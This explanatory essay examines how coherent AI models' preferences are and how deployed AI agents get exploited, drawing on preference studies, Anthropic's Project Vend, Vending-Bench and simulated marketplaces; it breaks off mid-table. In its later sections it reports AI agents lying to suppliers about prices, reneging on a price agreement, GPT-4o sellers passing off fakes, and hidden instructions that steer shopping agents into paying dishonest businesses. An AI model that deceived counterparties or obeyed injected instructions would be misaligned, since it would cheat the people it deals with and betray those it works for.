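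| Yearly cost to the customer | Bank with hidden fees | Rival with no hidden fees |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the fees | $120 | $100 |
| Knows how to avoid them | $60 | $100 |

If the rival runs an advertisement explaining the fees, customers who understand it will see that they do best by staying with the first bank and avoiding the fees. The rival has paid for the advertisement and gained no customers. Laibson calls this the curse of education, because a customer who has learned about the fees is no longer profitable for anyone.

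The banks in this example don't profit from the deception either. They charge $100 per customer on average and spend $100. The customers who pay the fees subsidise the ones who avoid them. So a regulator who looked for unusually high profits would find none, and competition between the banks would not end the fees.

The arrangement breaks down if enough customers learn to avoid the fees. As the share who pay them falls, the bank has to charge more for the account, and once that share is below a quarter, customers who know how to avoid the fees are better off with the rival. The rival's advertisement would then work, but only after somebody else had taught most of the customers.

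Customers learn something from paying fees. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, including Gabaix and Laibson, studied late-payment, cash-advance and over-limit fees in four million monthly credit card statements. New account holders paid about $15 a month in these fees, and their payments fell by 75% over the first three years. Paying a fee one month made people about 40% less likely to pay one the next.

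People also forgot some of what they had learned from paying fees. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect of this learning faded by about 10% a month after the last fee. But people kept paying new fees, and these reminders outweighed the forgetting.

Credit card fees are one of the clearest cases of people learning from real losses outside a laboratory. Customers learned to avoid a particular fee on a particular card, though with some relapse. This learning looks narrow, but card statements can't show whether customers also became more careful about gym contracts or printer ink. Customers may also miss a payment date because they forget it, not because their preferences are inconsistent.

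### When to teach, ruin or keep a victim

Chu and Chu wanted their participants to notice the money pump. Someone running one for profit would usually prefer that the victim didn't notice. How quickly they take the victim's money depends on how long they expect the opportunity to last.

Suppose a trader could take all of somebody's $1,000 savings today, or could take $10 a month, which the person would not miss. Each month there is some chance that the person will catch on or that a rival will get to them first. If that chance is 5%, the trader can expect to collect $10/0.05, or $200, by going slowly, so it pays to take the $1,000 now. If the chance is 0.5%, going slowly is worth $2,000, and the trader does better to keep the victim solvent and unaware. (Interest would make waiting somewhat less attractive.)

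Anonymous traders who meet a victim once, and who know that others are looking for victims too, should therefore behave like the first trader. They may ruin people, and if those people had been affecting prices, the money left in the market then belongs to more consistent traders, but new people keep arriving. A gym, a bank or a card company is more like the second trader, because it has a contract with a customer who earns a salary and makes a payment every month, and it would lose those payments if the customer went bankrupt.

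Such a firm also has reason to look for customers who learn slowly. Laibson cites a 2018 study by Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar of credit card offers mailed to Americans. Less educated people got offers with lower introductory interest rates but much higher fees for paying late or going over the limit.

Teaching an exploited agent is worthwhile only for someone who gains from its improvement. A competitor gains if the customers it teaches then switch to it, but in the bank example this happens only after most customers have already learned. A person's employer or family may gain from teaching that person, and a government may want to protect him or her. The owner of a software agent has a direct reason to repair it, because the owner bears the losses.

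An exploiter can unintentionally teach its victims to avoid being exploited. A credit card late fee appears on the statement as a separate charge with an obvious cause, which may be why cardholders learn to avoid it. But a gym charges the same $70 every month whether or not the member goes, so no single payment looks like a mistake. Firms that make their charges hard to notice will tend to keep their customers longer, so competition between exploiters may favour those whose victims learn the least.

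## How coherent current AI models are and what made them so

Credit card holders learn to avoid late fees by paying a few. The language models behind chatbots and AI agents rarely learn from losses this way, because they often start a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and any money they lose belongs to someone else. Some models still choose much more consistently than others, and researchers have begun to find out why.

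### Measuring a model's coherence

A researcher can put thousands of questions to a language model, each in a fresh conversation. Some researchers offer the model gambles and check whether its choices fit expected utility theory. Others give it a budget and check whether its purchases satisfy GARP. Researchers also ask about many pairs of options and count how often the model's preferences form a cycle, and they repeat questions with different wording or with the options in another order. An answer that depends on which option comes first is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

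The shopper with the apples and loaves got 0.8 on the usual GARP score, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. Suppose an AI shopping assistant has $100 a week for rice and beans. In the first week both cost $1 a packet, and it buys 90 packets of rice and 10 of beans. In the second week rice costs 50 cents and beans cost $1.50, and it buys 35 of rice and 55 of beans. The second basket would have cost $90 in the first week, and the first basket would have cost $60 in the second. The assistant's choices contradict each other because each week it could have bought the other week's basket for less. If both budgets were just under $90, it could not have afforded the second basket in the first week, and the contradiction would disappear. The index is therefore 0.9.

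That score makes the assistant look more coherent than it is, because it ignores the $40 gap in the second week. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it was cheap, sell it to the assistant when it was expensive, and make $50 on every $200 of sales. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) discusses other indices that measure how much an adversary could extract this way.

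Andrews also reviews earlier tests of language models. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas, including food and risky investments. Its average index was above 0.997, higher than people's in similar experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and an agent that always spends half its money on each good would get a perfect score without comparing them. Another researcher found that GPT-style role prompts, such as telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert, made its choices much less consistent with GARP.

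### Reasoning models and conversational models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, while conversational models mostly answer straight away. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 360 Americans and 20 models of both kinds chose between pairs of gambles.

The experiment had only three basic pairs of gambles, but the researchers presented them in many ways. They changed the order of the gambles, turned gains into losses, and asked for an answer alone, with a one-sentence explanation or with a mathematical one. Some versions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past results. Each model answered each version ten times. The researchers compared its answers with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

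Among the leading models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) came close to this agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the theory.

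A low correlation doesn't prove that a model is incoherent, since an expected-utility maximiser can dislike risk and turn down the higher average payoff. Changing an answer because the gambles have swapped places is harder to reconcile with coherence. The reasoning models hardly ever did this, and their choices depended little on whether the amounts were gains or losses. The conversational models were sensitive to both the order of the gambles and the switch between gains and losses, and the switch affected them more than it affected people.

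All the models moved away from the highest average payoff when they saw past results instead of the odds. The leading reasoning models changed moderately, and the conversational models changed dramatically. Most open-weight reasoning models also changed a lot. This matters because real decisions seldom come with stated odds.

Most models came closer to maximising the payoff when they had to give a one-sentence reason, but they often did worse when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may produce a longer answer without reasoning any better.

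To find the source of the difference between the two groups, the researchers compared models from the same family. The ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. They saw similar differences in the larger Qwen3-30B and in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They concluded that training for mathematical reasoning was a key factor. Larger size also improved consistency, but a smaller reasoning model could be more consistent than a leading conversational one.

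They also tested models partway through training and found that two later stages, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers and from rewards for correct ones, had no systematic effect. They suggest that most of the difference may arise earlier, when the model learns to imitate worked examples.

### More coherence without any exploitation

Developers were trying to make these models better at mathematics, and the models' choices between gambles became more consistent as a side effect. Nobody ran a money pump on the models to make them consistent, so an agent can become more coherent without being exploited, at least in this narrow sense.

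The result gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI trained on many tasks will learn general ways of avoiding waste. But his argument relies on bad results pushing a system to improve. If the models became consistent mainly by copying worked solutions, their consistency may come more from the people or models that wrote those solutions than from any losses of their own.

The models may also have learned the specific rule of multiplying payoffs by their probabilities and picking the option with the larger total. That rule is enough to satisfy all four axioms when the payoffs are sums of money and the odds are known, but it doesn't help a model choose between two jobs, or between telling a lie and breaking a promise.

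Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms directly. They too found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. But in the tests of continuity and independence, they told the models to maximise their monetary gain. One independence question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. To answer correctly, a model needs to do little more than notice that $30 is more than $20, so this is a far easier test than the Allais gambles. The tests of completeness and transitivity are more informative, because they included moral questions for which the researchers set no goal.

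Tak and colleagues looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. When it knew the odds, its choices mostly followed average payoffs, but it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. If someone prefers the known odds whichever outcome they have to bet on, no single estimate of the unknown odds can explain their choices. Andrews points out that expected utility theory rules out this aversion to ambiguity, though some people may want a cautious AI system to have it.

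It isn't always clear that these answers express preferences. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then it chose the $30.

The same model never gambled when a prompt told it to act mildly afraid, and it took some bad bets when told to act angry. Its scores on the axioms fell only modestly, so it was fairly consistent within each role. Andrews thinks it is natural to test a model within one role, since it isn't obvious that different roles should agree. But a trader who controls the prompt could buy a gamble cheaply from the model when it acts afraid and sell it back at a higher price when it acts angry, and the model's owner would lose the difference.

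### Preferences about the whole world

Money gives a model an obvious quantity to maximise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about a much wider range of outcomes. They showed the models two outcomes at a time from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's.

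Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, including some that the researchers held back, its preferences are close to a single ranking.

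The fit improved as models grew more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a circle, whereas random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

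This is some of the broadest evidence that AI models can become more coherent without anyone exploiting them or aiming for coherence. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data explains why the models' values also became more alike, but they did not test what made each model more consistent.

Although the larger models had fewer circular preferences, they were more like people in how they treated time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a larger sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which an extra month matters much more when it is near than when it is far away, and this curve fitted better as models became more capable. The researchers take this as a sign that the models care about the distant future. But someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then prefer the $100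 when the thirtieth day arrives. This is roughly why Nell kept moving her spending money back and forth.

The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose whichever option came first would look indifferent between the two.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the conclusion of *Utility Engineering*. They argue, much as Shah did with the twitching robot, that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the preferences still make sense when the options change.

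They took outcomes from the same list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. A set about religious freedom, for instance, might start with people who may worship only at home and end with people who may worship anywhere. After several rounds of checks, 100 sets remained. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passes on a set and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. A model that chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% would fail.

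On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. But when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could evidently tell which version was better, but the difference did not reliably affect how they compared that version with something else.

The pass rate is hard to interpret on its own. One small dip among seven figures is enough to fail, so a model with sensible but slightly noisy preferences could score badly. A model that ignored the differences between the versions would pass every time, because its figures would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, with notably flat figures. The lowest score, 10.1%, went to a version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its choices followed the order of the versions more often than almost any other model's did, but the researchers calculated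 its preferences from its internal probabilities, so even a tiny dip would have counted against it.

Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these difficulties.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
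| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, but it made little difference to two of the others and lowered GLM-4.5's score. Larger models did not consistently score higher, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. These models also cover a narrower range of ability than the ones in *Utility Engineering*, so coherence could increase with scale and then level off.

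The benefit of reasoning also depended on the subject. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from, and people disagree more about religion than about saving lives. If so, reasoning may help a model apply values it already holds fairly steadily, without determining what its values are.

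### Irrelevant options and close calls

Models without reasoning can look very coherent on a simple task. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve of them to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter. For open models, the researchers could read the internal scores behind that letter, which show how strongly a model prefers one portfolio as well as which one it prefers.

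The models' preferences were transitive and continuous in nearly every test. They almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. All of them were risk-averse, though how strongly varied by developer.

But the models were also sensitive to things that should not matter. Moving a portfolio to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model preferred it. So could adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. If a model favours the first portfolio over the second by three to one, an obviously bad third option should leave that ratio alone. (Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is not the same as the independence axiom.)

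These changes reversed a model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent between the options. The same model could therefore pass a test that offers clear choices and fail one full of close ones, which may partly explain why conversational models did so much worse in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. A trader who controlled the order of the options could also move such a model back and forth between two portfolios, charging a fee for each switch. The fees would have to be small, because a large fee would mean the choice was no longer close.

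### Ratings, choices and the missing reversal test

Preference reversals in people arise largely because they price bets one at a time but choose between them side by side. Nobody seems to have published a version of the human experiment in which language models both choose between P-bets and $-bets and price them. The closest evidence comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which compared models' ratings of wins and losses with their choices between gambles.

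Ten models rated how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. When they rated one amount at a time, they gave even small sums strong ratings, and most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at about 50, but losses of the same size at only about −25. When two of the models also rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and most of the difference between gains and losses disappeared.

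Five of the nine main models chose a gamble over a sure sum at least 94% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average. They showed little sign of favouring gains. Marks and Vollberg found that a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did.

If a model priced bets the way it rates single amounts, it would hardly distinguish a £12 prize from a £2 one and would underprice the $-bet. It might then choose the $-bet but price the P-bet higher, which is the opposite of what most people do. But rating how an amount feels is different from pricing a bet, and a reasoning model asked for a price might simply calculate the average payoff, so only a direct test would show how models price these bets.

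Two other studies compared what models express in one setting with what they do in another. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models for general principles and then gave them specific choices. They found that small changes to the situation often flipped the choice. Some of these mismatches are not inconsistencies, though. For example, they asked models whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then told the model that it was Peter and asked whether he liked Veronica, who earned more, or Flora, who was better looking. A model could believe that most people go for looks and still choose Veronica.

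*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) inferred language models' preferences from 15 standard tests of attitudes such as generosity. The inferred preferences did not consistently predict how the same models behaved in three games about shared costs and resources. A statistical model fitted to their play in one game had some success predicting their play in the others, so there was some stability across the games that the standard tests had not captured.

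### Inconsistencies copied from people

Models also pick up inconsistencies from descriptions of human behaviour. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favoured a sure payment in Tenits more than the same payment in Tanas.

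They did this even when told only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a choice anyone would make if the currencies were worth the same. In another experiment, the models became more averse to losses after reading scientific abstracts reporting strong loss aversion in people, even though the abstracts described it as a bias.

The models copied people less when copying would cost them more. When the sure payment was worth only half as much as the alternative gamble, their preference for the favoured currency was weaker but still present. The market discipline hypothesis also predicts that expensive errors will be rarer, but only after a trader has lost money on them. These models had not lost anything, so they must have been responding to the cost as it appeared in the question.

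### Training for coherence directly

Developers could also train a model to be coherent, and Andrews proposes several ways to do it. Each starts from a theorem that choices or beliefs of some kind are consistent exactly when they pass a certain test. The developer invents problems, collects the model's answers and penalises the model according to how badly they fail the test. No human has to judge which answers are right.

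The simplest version of the penalty applies to beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. Somebody could sell it two tickets for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if it rains and the other paying the same if it doesn't. They would collect 60 cents and pay out 50, whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest sure profit per dollar of bets, here 10 cents. For purchases, Andrews suggests subtracting the critical cost efficiency index from 1, so the shopping assistant would get a penalty of 0.1. A third penalty covers beliefs and preferences together, based on whether a model's investments fit expected utility theory.

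Training on the first of these penalties would amount to simulated exploitation, because the penalty would be proportional to what a trader could take from the model by exploiting its inconsistency. Andrews has not tested any of the penalties, but describes related experiments that have improved models' beliefs. In 2025 Nikhil Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts also became harder to exploit through arbitrage, though the researchers had not aimed for this. Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that updates its beliefs correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. This transfer was from one set of beliefs to another, not to preferences.

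Attempts to train preferences have mostly changed what a model prefers. Buchanan and Foster gave a model a chosen attitude to risk with high precision. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Training raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions and reduced its political bias. But the model was no better at acting on its preferences. In open-ended questions, it picked its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training.

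*GARP-EFM* (2026) also describes training a model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP, but the aim was to predict what real shoppers would buy, and the study did not have the model make purchases of its own. The training improved the model's predictions, even though only 20 of the 154 shoppers in the data satisfied GARP themselves.

Ordinary training may already make models more consistent. To teach a model which answers people like, developers often fit a second model that gives every possible answer a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that assuming a single score is stricter than GARP. It adds that some newer training methods relax this assumption, and that no study has yet tested the resulting models for GARP.

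If a developer used the penalty for inconsistent purchases, the model could avoid it by always spending a fixed share of its budget on each good. Chu and Chu's participants could do something similar by giving the higher price to whichever bet they had just chosen. The penalty would fall to zero, but the model might still choose inconsistently between the Allais gambles, or between two portfolios that had swapped places. The developer would have to test the model on problems the penalty didn't cover to find out whether it had learned anything more general.

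## What exploitation does to deployed AI agents

A developer can penalise a model for inconsistency before anyone has exploited it. Once people use the model to trade, other traders may find its weaknesses before the developer does. But a loss does not change the model by itself, so it can make the model's preferences more coherent only if someone or something acts on it.

### Four routes from a loss to a change

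Suppose an AI purchasing agent makes a series of contract swaps with a supplier, and ends up with its original contract and $2 less.

An exploited agent might make a note of what happened. A note such as "avoid this supplier" blocks some trades, and "never pay to get back what you already had" blocks many more. If the agent reads its notes before every decision, it may act as though its preferences had changed, but if it loses the note, it will make the same trades again.

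The operator, the business that runs the agent, might add a check, such as requiring a person to approve every swap. This blocks the trade, but the agent would still make it if it could. New instructions can do more by changing a model's apparent preferences. The small model that Tak and colleagues tested never gambled when its prompt told it to act mildly afraid. But the change lasts only while the instructions stay in the prompt.

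The developer might retrain the model, which could change its preferences in every conversation, including ones that have nothing to do with contracts. Or retraining might only teach the model to refuse this kind of swap, which would be local patching.

The operator might instead switch to a rival's model. This doesn't change any model's preferences, but it makes models that lose money less common. It favours coherence only if coherent models earn the operator more overall, after usage fees.

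### A $2 exploit and 10,000 sessions

Suppose a company's shopping agent handles 500 sessions a day and remembers nothing from one session to the next. A trader discovers a money pump that takes $2 from the agent each round. Even if the agent notices after one round and refuses a second, the next session starts with the same preferences. After 10,000 sessions, or 20 days, the trader has made $20,000.

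In Chu and Chu's experiment, the people who fell for the money pump on their first pair of bets stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds. At $2 a round, a trader would have made an average of $3.40 from each person and then had to find someone else with the same weakness. A trader exploiting the model could move on to any of its other sessions, because all 10,000 share the weakness.

| What happens after the first loss | Sessions exploited | Trader's takings |
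|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| The operator blocks the trade after three days | 1,500 | $3,000 |
| The agent's sessions share their notes every night | 500 | $1,000 |
| Sessions run one at a time and share notes at once | 1 | $2 |

Whether anyone responds depends partly on whose money the agent loses. A company that loses $1,000 a day will probably investigate. If 10,000 customers lose $2 each, they may never notice, so there may be very little pressure to fix a $20,000 problem. The developer doesn't lose anything directly in either case.

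One change to the model protects every later session, so repairs spread as easily as losses do. But the trader can pay for access to the same model and practise on it in private. If finding a new version of the exploit costs $500, the trader recovers that after 250 sessions, or half a day. An operator who takes three days to block each version will lose $3,000 every time, which gives the trader good reason to keep looking for new ones.

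### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and chatted with customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

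Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking them up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

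One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

Claudius's discounts are the closest thing in the project to incoherent preferences. Claudius seemed to prefer a shop without discounts when it considered the business as a whole, but preferred to give a discount when a customer asked for one. Anthropic suspects, more simply, that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what people asked. An agent that cared a little about profit and a lot about pleasing customers could have coherent preferences and still lose money every day. Claudius may even have agreed to end the discounts to please the person who had complained about them.

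In the second phase, which Anthropic described in another *Project Vend* report that December, the shop moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It had instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic did not train a model for shopkeeping, so the improvements had to come from better tools, new instructions and more capable general-purpose models.

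The shop largely stopped having money-losing weeks. Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes, but it is hard to be sure because many things changed at once and the employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the fall in discounts overstates the improvement, because Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up an item's whole price instead of part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

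Customers found new weaknesses too. One employee falsely claimed that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff was the real chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which they could have resold at a profit. That comes close to arbitrage, but it relies on the shop lacking information about gold's value.

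An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price changed. Suppliers were charging between 50 and 80 cents. If the January price had been 80 cents, the shop would have owed $60, and if it had been 50 cents, the engineer would have owed $60. An agent with coherent preferences could make such a bet, but a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and neither agent realised this until another employee told them.

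Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test both the old and new setups. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The machine went bankrupt, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. (The AI-run store in that title was losing money as well, but it had no customers, so exploitation can hardly have been the reason.)

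So most of the shop's losses came from persuasion, lies and poor information. An agent that satisfied every axiom could have lost money in the same ways, as Bales argued. It can also be hard to tell what counts as a loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded with one another on behalf of people. One agent, whose owner had said it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. An observer who didn't know about this permission might have concluded that somebody had tricked the agent.

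### From victims to exploiters

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The most successful models tend to find good prices, either by haggling persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

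Models have become much better at this. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35 and the later Grok 4.7 with $10,537. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with $15,515. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 its predecessor, Opus 5, made.

Knowing about the traps doesn't guarantee success. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth despite recognising the test and remembering details of a paper about it. The model suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake, haggled weakly, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Descriptions of past exploits can evidently reach later models, presumably through their training text, but in this case they may have made the model too suspicious.

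Some agents now exploit others. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, and it made about 50% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from lying, but operators who choose the models that earn the most may unintentionally end up with more dishonest ones.

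In another version of the test, several models run competing machines at the same location. In one game in July 2026, they were all buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed (Reece 2026, quoting the news site TechCrunch).

Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus accused Sol of manipulation and later also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it punish Opus.

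Opus clearly learned from this loss that Sol might not keep a promise, and it did so within a single game, without retraining. Its goal had been to make money all along, so the loss seems to have changed its beliefs and strategy but not its preferences.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they are buying

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Prices were fixed, and buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying. A seller earned $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 from passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one. The deception left the buyer $4 worse off.

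Buyer ratings were not enough to keep sellers honest. About 46 of the 357 sales in an average run were fakes, though nobody had told the sellers to cheat. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every answer included taking advantage of the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer matter. Many also included returning under a new identity.

The researchers then let sellers back up their claims with an $8 deposit. If the claim was false, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the deposit. A seller who cheated and faced a challenge would therefore lose $2. If buyers challenge a fraction p of false claims, cheating earns an average of

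6 − 8p

dollars per sale, which is less than the honest $4 once p is above a quarter. With deposits available, fakes fell to 14 of about 462 sales, and both buyers and sellers did better on average.

Lei and colleagues think the deposits changed how sellers reasoned. The sellers' written reasoning had been mostly about repairing their reputations, and it became mostly about quality and truthful advertising. But a seller who cares only about profit will also start thinking about quality once honesty is profitable. When the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, fakes were almost as common with deposits (8 per run) as without them (about 10). Removing the deposits partway through a run would be a better test, because sellers whose preferences had changed would stay honest.

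In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for expert services, such as car repairs, in which the seller diagnoses the problem and then chooses the treatment. The buyers lost money because sellers deceived them, and more consistent preferences would not have helped. The buyers might have protected themselves by thinking harder about the sellers' incentives, but Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 often failed to do this.

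In their set-up, a customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and having it solved is worth 10. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. In one version of the market, sellers must charge for the treatment they provide. Suppose one seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, while another charges 3 and 6. The first earns 1 on either treatment, so it has no reason to cheat. The second earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so if it is self-interested, it will always provide the cheap one. A customer can therefore expect to gain 5 from the first seller but only 2 from the second, even though the second charges less for the expensive treatment.

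GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked for low prices and ignored these incentives. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and more customers entered the market, but sellers kept trying to cheat unless the researchers had given them a goal that included other people's welfare. The customers could see their past prices and payoffs, but this feedback didn't lead them to discipline the sellers.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses such as restaurants. Some businesses used fake credentials, false claims of popularity, or hidden instructions for the shopping agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics, but hidden instructions led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses. These losses came from deception, and an attacker who used hidden instructions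 was in effect giving the agent orders.

Agents in the same simulation also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times as much influence as a better offer. This weakness is harder to classify. An agent that picks whichever of two restaurants replies first isn't acting on a stable preference about restaurants, but accepting the first adequate offer can be a consistent policy for someone who wants to save time. To tell whether the agent is saving time, a researcher could give it both offers at once and see whether it still favours the one at the top of the list.

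### Whether competition disciplines AI traders

Since the 1960s, economists have known that people in a simple auction quickly find the price at which supply equals demand, even though none of them knows it at the start. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to repeat one of Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. In theory, they should make six trades a round at $2. The agents could see all earlier offers and trades, and each market ran for five rounds.

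In this table, price error is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2. Gains captured are the traders' total profits as a share of the highest possible total. The AI figures are averages over ten markets.

| Traders | Price error, first round | Price error, last round | Gains captured, first round | Gains captured, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
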